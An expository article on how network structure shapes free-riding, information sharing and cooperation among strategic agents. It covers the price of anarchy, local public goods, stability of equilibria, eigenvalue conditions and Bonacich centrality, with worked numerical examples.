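# How network structure affects cooperation and information sharing among strategic agents

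## The setting: agents on a network, and the gap between equilibrium and optimum

Strategic agents on a network each pursue their own goals and deal directly with only some of the others. Farmers learn from the farms next to theirs, firms compete with only some of their rivals, and software agents exchange messages with the few systems they can access. Such agents usually find out less, tell each other less and contribute less to common efforts than would be best for the group. The size of this shortfall depends partly on how many connections there are, how evenly they are spread among the agents, and what passes along them. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have studied this dependence mostly since the 1990s.

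### Networks and their shapes

A network, or graph, is a set of agents and the links between pairs of them. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is linked to, and its degree is the number of its neighbours. A path is a chain of links from one agent to another that doesn't pass any agent twice, and a network is connected if every pair of agents is joined by a path. *Games on Networks*, a survey by Jackson and Zenou (2012), uses these definitions. Links run both ways unless otherwise stated. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so four agents have six.

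A few network shapes recur throughout the literature. In a clique, every agent is linked to every other. In a star, one agent, the centre, is linked to each of the others, the leaves, which have no links among themselves. A ring is a closed loop. With four agents, a clique has six links and a density of 1, a star has three links and a density of one half, and a ring has four links and a density of two thirds. In a regular network, all agents have the same degree. Rings and cliques are regular, but stars with more than two agents are not.

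Networks with similar density can have very different structures. A hundred agents have 4,950 possible links. A star uses 99 of them and a ring uses 100, so both have a density of about 2 per cent. But the centre of the star has 99 neighbours and each leaf has one, while every agent on the ring has two. News travels between any two leaves of the star in two steps, but may need as many as fifty to travel between two agents on the ring.

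### What a link carries

A link in a network can affect payoffs, so that what my neighbour does makes me better or worse off. It can also carry messages, or let me observe what my neighbour has done in the past. Researchers often merge these three functions, and a drawing of the network does not show which of them its links serve. Two cafés on one street, for example, take customers from each other and can read each other's prices through the window, though the owners may never speak.

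Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, notes that models of repeated play on networks typically confine interaction, observation and information exchange to one fixed set of relationships. Other models relax this restriction. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, lets payoffs depend on everyone's actions, while agents observe and communicate with only their neighbours. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, instead makes payoffs depend on neighbours' actions and lets agents communicate with everyone. Her example is a firm in which each member's pay depends on the effort of direct colleagues, nobody can observe effort, and anyone can e-mail the whole staff.

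Because of this difference, Benso and Laclau reach different answers to the same question, which is when patient agents who interact repeatedly can sustain every outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. In Benso's setting, under a mild technical condition, they can if the network stays connected after any one agent is removed, as every clique of three or more does. In Laclau's setting, no clique can sustain all these outcomes. A member whose payoff drops knows that someone slacked but not who, and the other witnesses saw the same drop, so no one can show which members are innocent.

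What an agent sees matters just as much. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) concerns agents who decide one after another, each with some private evidence. If the last agent can see her neighbours' evidence, the network affects her only through who those neighbours are. If she sees only their choices, the links among earlier agents also matter, because they shaped those choices.

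### Equilibrium, optimum and the price of the gap

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices that maximizes welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily the social optimum.

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, proposed measuring this gap by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum, now known as the price of anarchy. In the paper's simplest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical lines, and the delay on a line equals its traffic. If each user picks a line by tossing a coin, neither can expect a shorter delay by switching, since the other is equally likely to be on either line. Half the time they pick the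 same line, which then carries two units; otherwise each line carries one. The busier line therefore carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if the users coordinated, so the price of anarchy is at least 3/2. The paper proves that with two identical lines it never exceeds 3/2, however many users there are.

The worst equilibrium can be a misleading guide if somebody can suggest a better one. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues therefore study the best equilibrium, and call the ratio of its cost to the optimal cost the price of stability. In one example, *k* users can share either of two connections, one costing 1 and one costing *k*, and those who use a connection split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive connection, each pays 1, and nobody gains by moving alone to the cheap one, which would also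 cost them 1. The price of anarchy is therefore *k*, but the price of stability is 1, because everyone using the cheap connection is also an equilibrium.

Both papers use costs. When the measure is welfare, the ratio becomes the optimum divided by the equilibrium, so 1 still means no loss and larger values mean greater loss. Some authors report the reciprocal.

Three agents in a line are enough to show all of this. A, B and C, with links A–B and B–C, form a star with B at the centre. Each can look up a fact at a cost of 0.6 and post it where its neighbours can read it. Knowing the fact is worth 1 to an agent, whoever looked it up. This is a small case of the "best-shot" game that Jackson and Zenou present, and like their treatment, it leaves out agents who randomise.

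| Who pays | Payoffs of A, B, C | Welfare | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No: anyone gains by paying |
| A | 0.4, 1, 0 | 1.4 | No: C gains by paying |
| B | 1, 0.4, 1 | 2.4 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 1.8 | No: either gains by stopping |
| A and C | 0.4, 1, 0.4 | 1.8 | Yes |
| All three | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | No: anyone gains by stopping |

(The cases with C alone, or B and C, mirror those with A.) The optimum is for B to pay, and since that is also an equilibrium, the price of stability is 1. In the worst equilibrium, A and C both pay for the same fact, so the price of anarchy is 2.4/1.8, or about 1.33. No agent gains by changing this alone. If A stops paying, its payoff drops from 0.4 to 0, because B has posted nothing. B has no reason to start paying, because it already reads the fact for free. Only a joint change would raise the total payoff, and B would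 lose by it.

Jackson and Zenou give a simple method for finding equilibria of this game on any network. It assigns one agent to pay and all its neighbours not to, then repeats this with any unassigned agent until none remains. Starting from B gives the good equilibrium and starting from A gives the bad one. Finding the best equilibrium on a large network is much harder.

Suppose instead that each of the three already holds a different fact, worth 1 to itself and 1 to each neighbour, and that telling one's neighbours costs 0.6. Telling now brings the teller nothing. The only equilibrium is silence, with a welfare of 3, while if everyone told, welfare would be 3 + 4 − 1.8 = 5.2. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 5.2/3, about 1.73, and no suggestion, however clever, gets the agents out of it in a single round. The network also affects what the optimum is. At a cost of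 1.5 only B should speak, since B has two listeners and the ends have one each. (These ratios need some care. If one left the value of an agent's own fact out of the sum, welfare under silence would be zero and the ratio infinite, though nobody's incentives would have changed.)

### Information as a local public good

A local public good is something that one agent provides and its neighbours also benefit from. Information fits this description well because using a fact does not use it up, and the fact tends to reach the finder's contacts rather than everyone. The finder bears the whole cost but weighs it only against its own benefit. If looking up the fact in the three-agent line cost 1.2 instead of 0.6, no one would do it, although the group would have a net gain of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 if B alone looked it up.

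Information is an imperfect example of a public good, because its holder can withhold it, while the owner of a street lamp cannot withhold its light. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that information is a strategic asset, which selfish actors have reason to protect. It adds that even someone who wants to share information may fail to do so. The seller of a sound used car would like to tell the buyer it is sound, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it. Some information does spread without anyone choosing to share it. In the model in *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024), farmers trying a new crop see their neighbours' successes, perhaps because a neighbour brings the crop to market or buys a new truck, but never see the failed attempts, which farmers have little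 reason to advertise.

How agents respond to their neighbours depends on the kind of activity. Actions are strategic substitutes when an agent does less as its neighbours do more. A household whose neighbour owns a ladder and lends it freely has less reason to buy one. They are strategic complements when an agent does more as its neighbours do more, as with a messaging app, which is worth more to someone whose friends use it. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, fit both into one formula:

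best action = action if alone − δ × (sum of neighbours' actions), and never below zero.

Efforts are substitutes when δ is positive and complements when it is negative. An agent who would spend 10 hours on a task alone, and whose neighbours together spend 8, will spend 6 if δ is 0.5 and 14 if δ is −0.5. Efforts to look things up are usually substitutes. Efforts that reinforce each other, such as studying with friends, are complements, and additional links affect them differently.

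Research on these games grew out of separate strands. In the 1990s economists studied how conventions spread among people who deal only with their neighbours, and how people learn from neighbours' experience; game theorists asked how many witnesses are needed to sustain cooperation; and computer scientists began to measure the efficiency lost to selfish routing. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) linked each agent's equilibrium effort to its position in the network, and *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) founded the study of goods that spill over along links. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2015), a survey chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, sorts later work into three approaches. The first starts from the distinction between substitutes and complements. The second assumes payoffs simple enough to solve for every agent's action exactly. The third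 assumes that agents choose without knowing whom they will meet, which surprisingly makes the analysis easier. *Networks* (Jackson, Rogers and Zenou, 2016) organises the economics of networks around externalities, the effects of one person's behaviour on the welfare of others.

### The puzzle of the added link

Adding a link can increase sharing, because it gives an agent access to what a new neighbour knows without removing any existing access. If A and C in the line are linked, the three agents form a clique, any single payment informs everyone, and the wasteful equilibrium in which two agents pay disappears.

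Now take two such lines, A–B–C and D–E–F, at the original cost of 0.6, with B and E paying. All six agents know the fact, and welfare is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. Add a link between B and E. E can now read what B posts, so E stops paying and gains 0.6. D and F, which are not on the new link, relied on E and now each have to pay. With three agents paying instead of two, welfare falls to 4.2. No equilibrium of the joined network does better, although the optimum is still 4.8. Bramoullé and Kranton show for local public goods in general that welfare can be higher when some links are missing.

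The trade-off is sharper when agents learn over time. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that a clique of any size collectively experiments only as much as one person would alone, because everyone expects to hear from the others. In a very long line, people keep experimenting until they learn the truth, but news travels slowly. As the network gets denser, the total amount the group discovers falls steadily, while the agents' welfare peaks at an intermediate density. Links can also weaken the motive to pass information on, since someone who would take the trouble to warn a friend may not bother if the friend has other informed neighbours.

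The question has become practical for AI agents that act for different owners. Hammond and colleagues stress that making each agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict between agents, because the owners' interests may diverge. They expect networks of such agents to be faster than human ones, larger because software is easy to copy, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost anyone. They also expect that the motive to keep information private will come to limit what capable agents share more than difficulty in communicating does. These forecasts are based on what the technology allows, not on measurements of real networks. If they are right, these agents will have more links than people do in exactly the setting where more links can leave a group knowing less.

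## Free-riding on what neighbours provide

The standard model of free-riding on a network comes from Bramoullé and Kranton (2007). Each agent decides how much effort to put into something useful, such as testing a new seed. Its direct neighbours benefit from that effort as much as it does, and agents further away don't benefit. There is evidence that people and firms do free-ride when they can learn from each other. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) cites one study in which information spillovers led oil companies to drill fewer exploratory wells, and another in which Indian farmers free-rode on their neighbours' trials of new seeds during the Green Revolution.

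### Topping up

Agent *i* chooses an effort *e*ᵢ, which can't be negative. If *S*ᵢ is the total effort of its neighbours, its payoff is

*b*(*e*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ) − *c* × *e*ᵢ

where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *b* is a benefit that grows with total effort, but ever more slowly. One more unit of effort brings the agent *b*′(*e*ᵢ + *S*ᵢ), the slope of the benefit curve at that point, and costs it *c*. Call *e*\* the total at which the slope equals *c*. Below *e*\* the agent gains by doing more, and above it by doing less, so

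best effort = *e*\* − *S*ᵢ, or zero if neighbours already provide *e*\* or more.

Each agent provides just enough to bring the total from itself and its neighbours up to *e*\*, and nothing if its neighbours already provide that much. This is the linear formula from the previous section with δ = 1, the case of perfect substitutes.

Suppose that *b*(*e*) = ln(1 + *e*) and *c* = 1/2. The slope of *b* is 1/(1 + *e*), which equals *c* when *e* is 1, so *e*\* = 1. An isolated agent therefore does one unit of work and gets ln 2 − 0.5 = 0.19. The welfare figures below are original calculations for this example, rounded to two decimals.

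In a clique of four, every agent benefits from the whole group's effort, so in equilibrium that effort must total exactly 1. If it were lower, anyone would gain by adding to it, and if it were higher, any contributor would gain by cutting back. Whether one agent does all the work or each does a quarter, welfare is 4 ln 2 − 0.5 = 2.27. When total effort is *E*, another unit is worth 4/(1 + *E*) to the group, which equals the cost of 1/2 when *E* is 7. Welfare at this optimum is 4 ln 8 − 3.5 = 4.82. Equilibrium effort is therefore a seventh of the optimal level, and the price of anarchy is 4.82/2.27 = 2.12. The price of stability is the same because every equilibrium has the same welfare.

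In a clique of ten, total effort is still 1 in equilibrium, but the optimum is 19. Welfare is 10 ln 2 − 0.5 = 6.43 in equilibrium and 10 ln 20 − 9.5 = 20.46 at the optimum, a ratio of 3.18. Agents are still better off in larger cliques, with equilibrium welfare per agent rising from 0.19 in isolation to 0.57 in the clique of four and 0.64 in the clique of ten. Linking four isolated agents to each other cuts their total effort from 4 to 1 and nearly triples their welfare, from 0.77 to 2.27. But each agent's gain in equilibrium can never exceed the benefit of one unit of effort, while the optimum keeps growing with the size of the group.

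### Who does the work

In a clique, the equilibrium condition fixes only the total effort. In most other networks it also limits who can contribute. Bramoullé and Kranton call an equilibrium specialised if every agent either does the full *e*\* or does nothing. In such an equilibrium, two contributors can't be neighbours, because each would already get *e*\* from the other and would stop. Every free-rider must have a contributor as a neighbour, or it would start working itself. The contributors therefore form what graph theorists call a maximal independent set, in which no two members are linked and every non-member is linked to a member. Conversely, if the members of any maximal independent set each do *e*\* and everyone else does nothing, nobody gains by changing, so the specialised equilibria correspond exactly to the maximal independent sets. The step-by-step method from the previous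 section on the best-shot game always finds such a set, so every network has a specialised equilibrium.

The same method works for both games because their best replies are closely related. In their later survey, Bramoullé and Kranton show that agents in the best-shot game pick whichever of two permitted actions is closer to their best reply in the game with continuous effort.

A star with three leaves has two maximal independent sets, the centre alone and the three leaves together, and these give its only equilibria. If the centre provides, all four agents benefit from one unit and only the centre bears the cost, so welfare is 4 ln 2 − 0.5 = 2.27, as in the clique. If the leaves provide, each gets 0.19 and the centre, which provides nothing and benefits from three units, gets ln 4 = 1.39, so welfare is 1.97. Welfare is lower because three agents provide instead of one, while the two extra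 units benefit only the centre, which values each additional unit less than the one before. At the optimum, the centre provides 7 units and welfare is 4.82, so the price of stability is 2.12 and the price of anarchy is 2.45.

On a ring of four agents, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes a third of a unit, so that each agent and its two neighbours together provide exactly 1. Welfare is 2.11. In two other equilibria, which are specialised, two opposite agents each contribute 1 and the other two benefit from both. Welfare is then 2 × 0.19 + 2 ln 3 = 2.58. Each contributor on the ring benefits two free-riders, whereas the leaves of the star, when they contribute, all benefit the same one. Bramoullé and Kranton find that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors are collectively linked to many agents.

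Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, find that the best equilibrium depends on how much agents value effort beyond *e*\*. If extra effort is worth almost as much as it costs, the best equilibrium in any network is close to the one whose contributors have the most links in total. If extra effort is worth almost nothing, only total cost matters. The best equilibrium in networks without closed loops is then the one with the fewest contributors, but in other networks spreading the effort can cost less than any specialised equilibrium. The star's two equilibria tie on total links, because the centre has three and the three leaves have one each. With any benefit curve that flattens, the equilibrium where only the centre contributes is better.

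### Which equilibria survive a small disturbance

An equilibrium is a poor prediction if one small mistake undoes it. Suppose the centre of the star contributes 1 and slips to 0.9. Each leaf then adds 0.1. The centre gets 0.3 from the three leaves and cuts its own effort to 0.7, so the leaves add more, until the centre contributes nothing and each leaf contributes 1. If instead the leaves are the contributors and one slips to 0.9, the centre still gets 2.9 and has no reason to act, so the leaf goes back to 1. The equilibrium where the centre contributes is therefore unstable, even though it has higher welfare than the stable one where the leaves contribute.

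Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) found that the only stable equilibria are specialised ones in which every free-rider has at least two contributors as neighbours. Many networks have no such equilibrium, the simplest being two linked agents. If one agent does all the work and its effort then falls from 1 to 0.9, the other can add 0.1. The new split is also an equilibrium, so neither has a reason to return to the old one.

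Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, argue that this criterion classifies too many equilibria as unstable. The two agents drift between different ways of splitting one unit, but the total always returns to 1. They therefore test whole connected sets of equilibria, and call a set stable if play returns to somewhere in it after any small disturbance. This matters for almost every sizeable network. At least 99.5 per cent of the 11,716,571 different ten-agent networks they checked have continuous ranges of equilibria.

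By their test, a connected set of equilibria is stable if it contains at least one specialised equilibrium and if, in every specialised equilibrium it contains, each contributor forms a clique with its dependants, the free-riders who have no other contributor as a neighbour. When a contributor provides less, dependants who are linked to one another share the task of making up the shortfall, so the total stays the same. Dependants who are not linked each make up the whole shortfall, and together they provide so much that the contributor stops providing. The clique therefore passes the test, and the star with its centre providing fails.

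Every network therefore has a stable set of equilibria, namely any that contains the largest possible group of contributors. If such a group failed the test, one of its members would have two dependants that aren't linked to each other, and replacing that member with both dependants would give a larger group, which is impossible. On the star, the largest group is the three leaves, and their equilibrium is the worse one. Stability also doesn't always determine what will happen. With four agents, five of the six possible networks have a single stable set, but with ten agents only 68 per cent do.

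### When an added link does harm

Adding a link can lower welfare. Suppose there are two separate stars with three leaves each. In the best equilibrium both centres provide, and welfare is 8 ln 2 − 1 = 4.55. If the two centres are linked, they can no longer both provide in equilibrium, because each would have access to the other's unit. In the best remaining equilibrium, one centre provides and the other free-rides, so the free-riding centre's three leaves must provide for themselves. The number of contributors rises from two to four, and the total cost of effort rises from 1 to 2. The free-riding centre now benefits from four units, one from the other centre and three from its own leaves, so its benefit rises from ln 2 = 0.69 to ln 5 = 1.61. This gain of 0.92 is slightly less than the extra cost of 1, and welfare falls to 7 ln 2 + ln 5 − 2 = 4.46.

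The loss is small compared with that in the previous section's six-agent best-shot example, where a second copy of the same fact was worth nothing. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives a similar best-shot case with two stars of five leaves each. Linking the centres cuts total payoff from 12 − 2*c* to 12 − 6*c* in the better of the new equilibria and to 12 − 10*c* in the worse one, where *c* is the cost of contributing. The paper also shows that the link's position matters. If it runs from one centre to a leaf of the other star, both centres can keep contributing. In the logarithmic example, this link raises welfare from 4.55 to 4.95, because the leaf now benefits from two units.

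Linking the centres raises the optimum from 9.64 to 10.89. The price of stability also rises, from 2.12 to 2.44, partly because the optimum is higher and partly because the agents do slightly worse in the best equilibrium.

However, the equilibrium that the link destroys in this example was already unstable. In the only stable outcome, all six leaves contribute, and welfare is 3.93 with or without the link. A better test is to add diagonal links to the ring of four, one at a time, and compare only the stable outcomes. The table includes the star for comparison.

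| Network of four agents | Links | Stable outcome | Welfare | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | The three leaves provide | 1.97 | 4.82 |
| Ring | 4 | Two opposite agents provide | 2.58 | 3.83 |
| Ring with one diagonal | 5 | The two agents off the diagonal provide | 2.58 | 4.82 |
| Clique | 6 | One unit, split in any way | 2.27 | 4.82 |

The first diagonal does not change the equilibrium, since it joins two free-riders. The second joins the two contributors. One unit is now enough for everybody, so the group contributes half as much and welfare falls by 0.31. The optimum stays the same.

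Bramoullé and colleagues prove that added links have this effect on effort in general. Let *x*ᵢ be the effort of agent *i* in units of *e*\*, and let δ again measure how far a neighbour's effort replaces one's own. Their proof uses the sum of all efforts, minus half the sum of their squares, minus δ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ for each pair of linked agents *i* and *j*. This quantity rises whenever an agent switches to its best reply, so the efforts that maximize it form an equilibrium. In any equilibrium it equals half the total effort, so the equilibrium that maximizes it also has the most effort. A new link only subtracts another term, which is never negative, so it can lower the highest total effort in equilibrium or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Welfare can still rise, because a given effort reaches more agents.

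### Imperfect substitutes and the lowest eigenvalue

A neighbour's result is often less useful than one's own, for example when two farmers have different soil. δ is then below 1. Bramoullé and colleagues show that the number of equilibria in any such game depends on a single feature of the network, its lowest eigenvalue.

This number is the network's lowest eigenvalue. If each agent has a number, not all zero, and the sum of its neighbours' numbers is the same multiple of its own number for every agent, that multiple is an eigenvalue. In a ring of four with the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 in order, each agent's neighbours sum to −2 times its own number, so −2 is an eigenvalue, and it is the lowest one. In a clique of four with the numbers 1, −1, 0, 0, the first agent's neighbours sum to −1, the second's to 1 and the others' to 0, so −1 is an eigenvalue, and again the lowest.

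These numbers can be read as measures of how strongly agents respond to a disturbance. Suppose that on the ring, agents 1 and 3 do a little more than in equilibrium and agents 2 and 4 do less by the same amount. Both of agent 1's neighbours have cut back, so it wants to do more than in equilibrium, by 2δ times the disturbance. If δ is below 1/2, that is less than the extra it is already doing, and the disturbance dies away. If δ is above 1/2, the disturbance grows until two opposite agents do all the work. In the clique, if one agent does a little more and another does less by the same amount, the other two see no change in the total and keep their effort the same. The first agent wants to do more by only δ times the disturbance, so the disturbance dies away for any δ below 1.

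The theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium if the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue is less than 1/δ. On the ring, the equilibrium is unique for δ below 1/2, and each agent does 1/(1 + 2δ) of *e*\*, or 0.56 of it at δ = 0.4. Above 1/2, the equal split is still an equilibrium but is no longer stable, and the two specialised equilibria also appear. The clique has more links, but its equilibrium is unique whenever δ is below 1, with each agent doing 1/(1 + 3δ) of *e*\*.

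In regular networks, the equilibrium is unique only if this condition holds. In other networks it can be unique even when the condition fails. The star with three leaves has a lowest eigenvalue of about −1.73, so the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium only for δ below 0.58, but the star has just one for every δ below 1. Once δ reaches 1/3, the centre does nothing in that equilibrium and the leaves do everything. The better equilibrium, in which the centre provides, exists only at δ = 1, when a neighbour's effort is a perfect substitute for one's own. At δ = 0.9, each leaf would add a little to what the centre gave it and the centre would then cut back, so this would not be an equilibrium.

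The lowest eigenvalue is most negative when a network has two sides, with many links between them and few within each. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks that each have six agents, nine links and three neighbours per agent. In the first, the agents form two sides of three, and each agent is linked to everyone on the other side and nobody on its own. Its lowest eigenvalue is −3. The second consists of two triangles joined by three links, and its lowest eigenvalue is −2. The equal split is therefore stable up to δ = 1/3 in the first network and up to δ = 1/2 in the second. Degree and density are the same in both, so they cannot explain the difference.

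The paper applies this to research by firms in two towns, each with four firms in a ring, and compares two ways of adding four links. If every firm gets one link to the other town, the lowest eigenvalue is −3. If only two firms in each town get such a link, and the other two are linked to each other, it is about −2.24. For δ between 1/3 and about 0.45, research is concentrated in a few firms in the first case and spread across all of them in the second. Research is concentrated in the first case because the network is two-sided, not because the links are distant.

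The eigenvalue doesn't change with density in a simple way. It is 0 for a network without links and −1 for any clique, and its absolute value is larger in between. For 19 agents in a circle, each linked to the nearest agents on both sides, the absolute value is largest when everyone has 14 neighbours. The condition can be used to check whether more than one outcome is possible, but not to assess welfare. Applying it also requires an estimate of δ, which is hard to obtain. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that the usual regressions for effects between neighbours can give wrong estimates because they ignore that effort can't be negative and that there may be several equilibria.

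### Agents who know only their own degree

In the models so far, every agent knows the whole network. Galeotti and colleagues assume instead that agents know only how many neighbours they have and how likely a neighbour is to have any given number of links. In the best-shot game, an agent with more neighbours is more likely to have one who provides the good, so it has less reason to provide the good itself. If agents with the same degree behave alike, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which agents below some threshold degree provide the good, agents above it don't, and those at the threshold may randomise.

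As an original example, suppose that a neighbour is equally likely to have one, two or three links, and that paying costs 0.5 for a benefit of 1. In equilibrium only agents with one link pay, so any given neighbour pays with probability 1/3. An agent with one link gets 0.5 by paying and expects 0.33 from waiting, so it pays. The chance that at least one neighbour pays is 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56 for an agent with two links and 0.70 for an agent with three, so both wait. Better-connected agents therefore expect to get more. But because nobody can see who else is paying, some agents get nothing, and sometimes two neighbours both pay. If the agents knew the network, no equilibrium would leave an agent with nothing.

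If everyone gains one more link, neighbours have two, three or four links with equal probability. Agents with two links, who never contributed before, now contribute 88 per cent of the time because there are no longer any agents with a single link to rely on. Even so, the chance that any given neighbour contributes falls from 0.33 to 0.29. Galeotti and colleagues prove that whenever connections are added in this game, an agent with a given number of links contributes at least as much as before, but a randomly chosen neighbour is less likely to contribute.

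On a star, any one of three conditions leads to the equilibrium in which the centre free-rides: agents don't know the full network, the equilibrium must be stable when agents make mistakes, or a neighbour's effort is even a slightly imperfect substitute for one's own. The equilibrium in which the centre works for everyone therefore seems unlikely to arise unless something outside the model supports it, such as payment or an obligation.

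### Other assumptions

The model also assumes that any agent could provide *e*\* by itself. *Constrained public goods in networks* (Allouch and King, 2019) drops this assumption. Each agent can provide at most one unit but wants a total of *k*. If *k* is a whole number, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone provides either one unit or nothing, where each contributor has at most *k* − 1 contributing neighbours and each free-rider has at least *k*. In a clique of four with *k* = 2, any two agents can be the contributors. If *k* = 2.5, the clique has no such equilibrium, because two contributors are too few and three are too many, so someone has to provide part of a unit. On the star with *k* = 2, the leaves contribute and the centre free-rides. If the centre contributed, each leaf would still want one more unit and provide it, so the centre would get three units from the leaves and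 have no reason to contribute.

The shape of the best reply matters less. Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, proves that a unique equilibrium exists without requiring best replies to be linear. The result must exclude very strong reactions to neighbours, or it would contradict the three equilibria on the ring.

However, welfare depends heavily on the payoffs behind the best reply. *The Importance of Network Topology in Local Contribution Games* (Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes, 2007) studies file-sharing networks with a payoff formula that leads to the same topping up. It concludes that hub-like networks have both the best and the worst equilibria. But in its formula, an agent that contributes nothing gets zero, however much its neighbours contribute. Each full contributor gets 1/2, so welfare is half the number of contributors. On the star with three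 leaves, welfare is 1.5 when the leaves provide and 0.5 when the centre does, which reverses the ranking in the logarithmic example. To tell whether an arrangement is good for the group, one therefore has to know what free-riders get from it as well as who contributes.

Links may also change, since an agent might drop a neighbour who never contributes or seek out one who does. In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2022), agents choose their links and how strong to make them, and the active agents form a well-connected core with a periphery around it. In related models, a few agents gather nearly all the information, a result known as the law of the few.

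Finally, agents in this model choose only once. Agents who choose repeatedly have another reason to delay, because they can wait for others' results before acting, and they can respond to their neighbours' past behaviour. In his doctoral thesis, Boosey (2013) ran an experiment in which people on a ring contributed to a local public good over several rounds and saw information about others between rounds. His model, which combines concern for others with learning, predicts three kinds of behaviour: free-riding, giving regardless of what others do, and conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. Many participants switched between them. Agents who top up what their neighbours provide give less when their neighbours give more, so where conditional cooperators are common, the model in this section predicts a response in the wrong direction.

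## When neighbours' efforts reinforce each other

When efforts are strategic complements, as when friends study together, agents don't cut back when their neighbours contribute. Corbo and colleagues mention another case, file-sharers who supply the parts of a file that others are missing. The group still does less than would be best, because each agent ignores how its effort helps its neighbours. Extra links make everyone better off, but they also make the loss from this shortfall larger relative to what the group could achieve.

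### Equilibrium and optimum

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, analysed the standard model. In its simplest form, agent *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, its neighbours' efforts add up to *S*ᵢ, and its payoff is

*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ²/2 + β × *x*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ

The first term is the value of the agent's own effort, the second is its cost, and the third is the gain from working alongside others. The number β measures how strongly efforts reinforce each other. A little more effort brings the agent 1 + β*S*ᵢ per unit and costs it *x*ᵢ per unit, so

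best effort = 1 + β × *S*ᵢ.

An isolated agent does one unit and gets 1/2. To solve for everyone at once, let G be a matrix with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if agents *i* and *j* are neighbours, and a 0 otherwise. The best replies then become *x* = **1** + βG*x*, with the solution

*x* = (I − βG)⁻¹ **1**

where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. In equilibrium 1 + β*S*ᵢ equals *x*ᵢ, so each agent's payoff is *x*ᵢ²/2.

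A planner who maximizes welfare would also count what agent *i* does for its neighbours. An extra unit from *i* raises each neighbour's payoff by β times that neighbour's effort, or β*S*ᵢ in total. The optimal effort is therefore 1 + 2β*S*ᵢ, and the solution is

*x* = (I − 2βG)⁻¹ **1**.

Putting this back into the payoffs shows that welfare at the optimum is half the sum of all efforts.

If every agent has *d* neighbours, everyone does the same amount, which is 1/(1 − β*d*) in equilibrium and 1/(1 − 2β*d*) at the optimum. Welfare per agent is 1/(2(1 − β*d*)²) in equilibrium and 1/(2(1 − 2β*d*)) at the optimum. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is

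(1 − β*d*)² / (1 − 2β*d*) = 1 + (β*d*)² / (1 − 2β*d*).

The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.01 when β*d* is 0.1, 1.23 when it is 0.3 and 3.03 when it is 0.45. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.) The equilibrium is unique, so the ratio is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

As β*d* approaches 1/2, the ratio grows without limit. From 1/2 up to 1 there is still an equilibrium but no optimum, because more joint effort always increases the total payoff. At 1 and above there is no equilibrium either, since each round of mutual encouragement raises effort by at least as much as the one before. Real efforts have limits (Bramoullé and Kranton's survey notes that a student can't study for more than 24 hours a day), so the model is least reliable where it predicts the largest losses.

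### Bonacich centrality

On irregular networks, agents exert different amounts of effort. Ballester and colleagues showed that each agent's equilibrium effort is proportional to its Bonacich centrality, a measure that the sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed in 1987. An agent's centrality is a weighted count of the walks that start from it. A walk is a route along links that, unlike a path, may pass the same agent more than once. A walk of *k* links counts as βᵏ, and staying put counts as 1.

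Walks of each length correspond to one round of reactions. In a star with three leaves and β = 0.15, suppose everyone starts with an effort of 1. The centre first adds 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 in response to its three leaves. The leaves also respond to the centre, which leads the centre to add another 3 × 0.15² = 0.07, for the three walks out to a leaf and back. The nine walks of three links add 0.03. Later rounds add less and less, and efforts converge to 1.55 for the centre and 1.23 for each leaf.

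The socially optimal efforts come from the same count of walks, with 2β in place of β. This doubles the weight on a direct link and multiplies the weight on a walk of five links by 32. The gap between equilibrium and optimal effort is therefore widest where there are many long walks, as in dense networks and around hubs.

The agent with the highest centrality isn't always the one whose removal would reduce total effort most, whom Ballester and colleagues call the key player. They identify the key player by counting all the walks that pass through each agent, including those that start elsewhere. In their example, a bridging agent has two neighbours in each of two cliques of five. These four neighbours have five links each, one more than the bridge. At β = 0.1, removing one of the four reduces total effort most. At β = 0.2, long walks count for more and the bridge is the key player, although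 its four neighbours each still work harder.

There is some evidence that centrality matters outside the model. Jackson and Zenou cite studies of teenagers' friendship networks in which the association between a teenager's delinquency and their friends' delinquency depends on the teenager's Bonacich centrality and on the density of the friendships. But teenagers also choose friends who resemble them, so these studies support the model only to the extent that they can separate friends' influence from the choice of similar friends.

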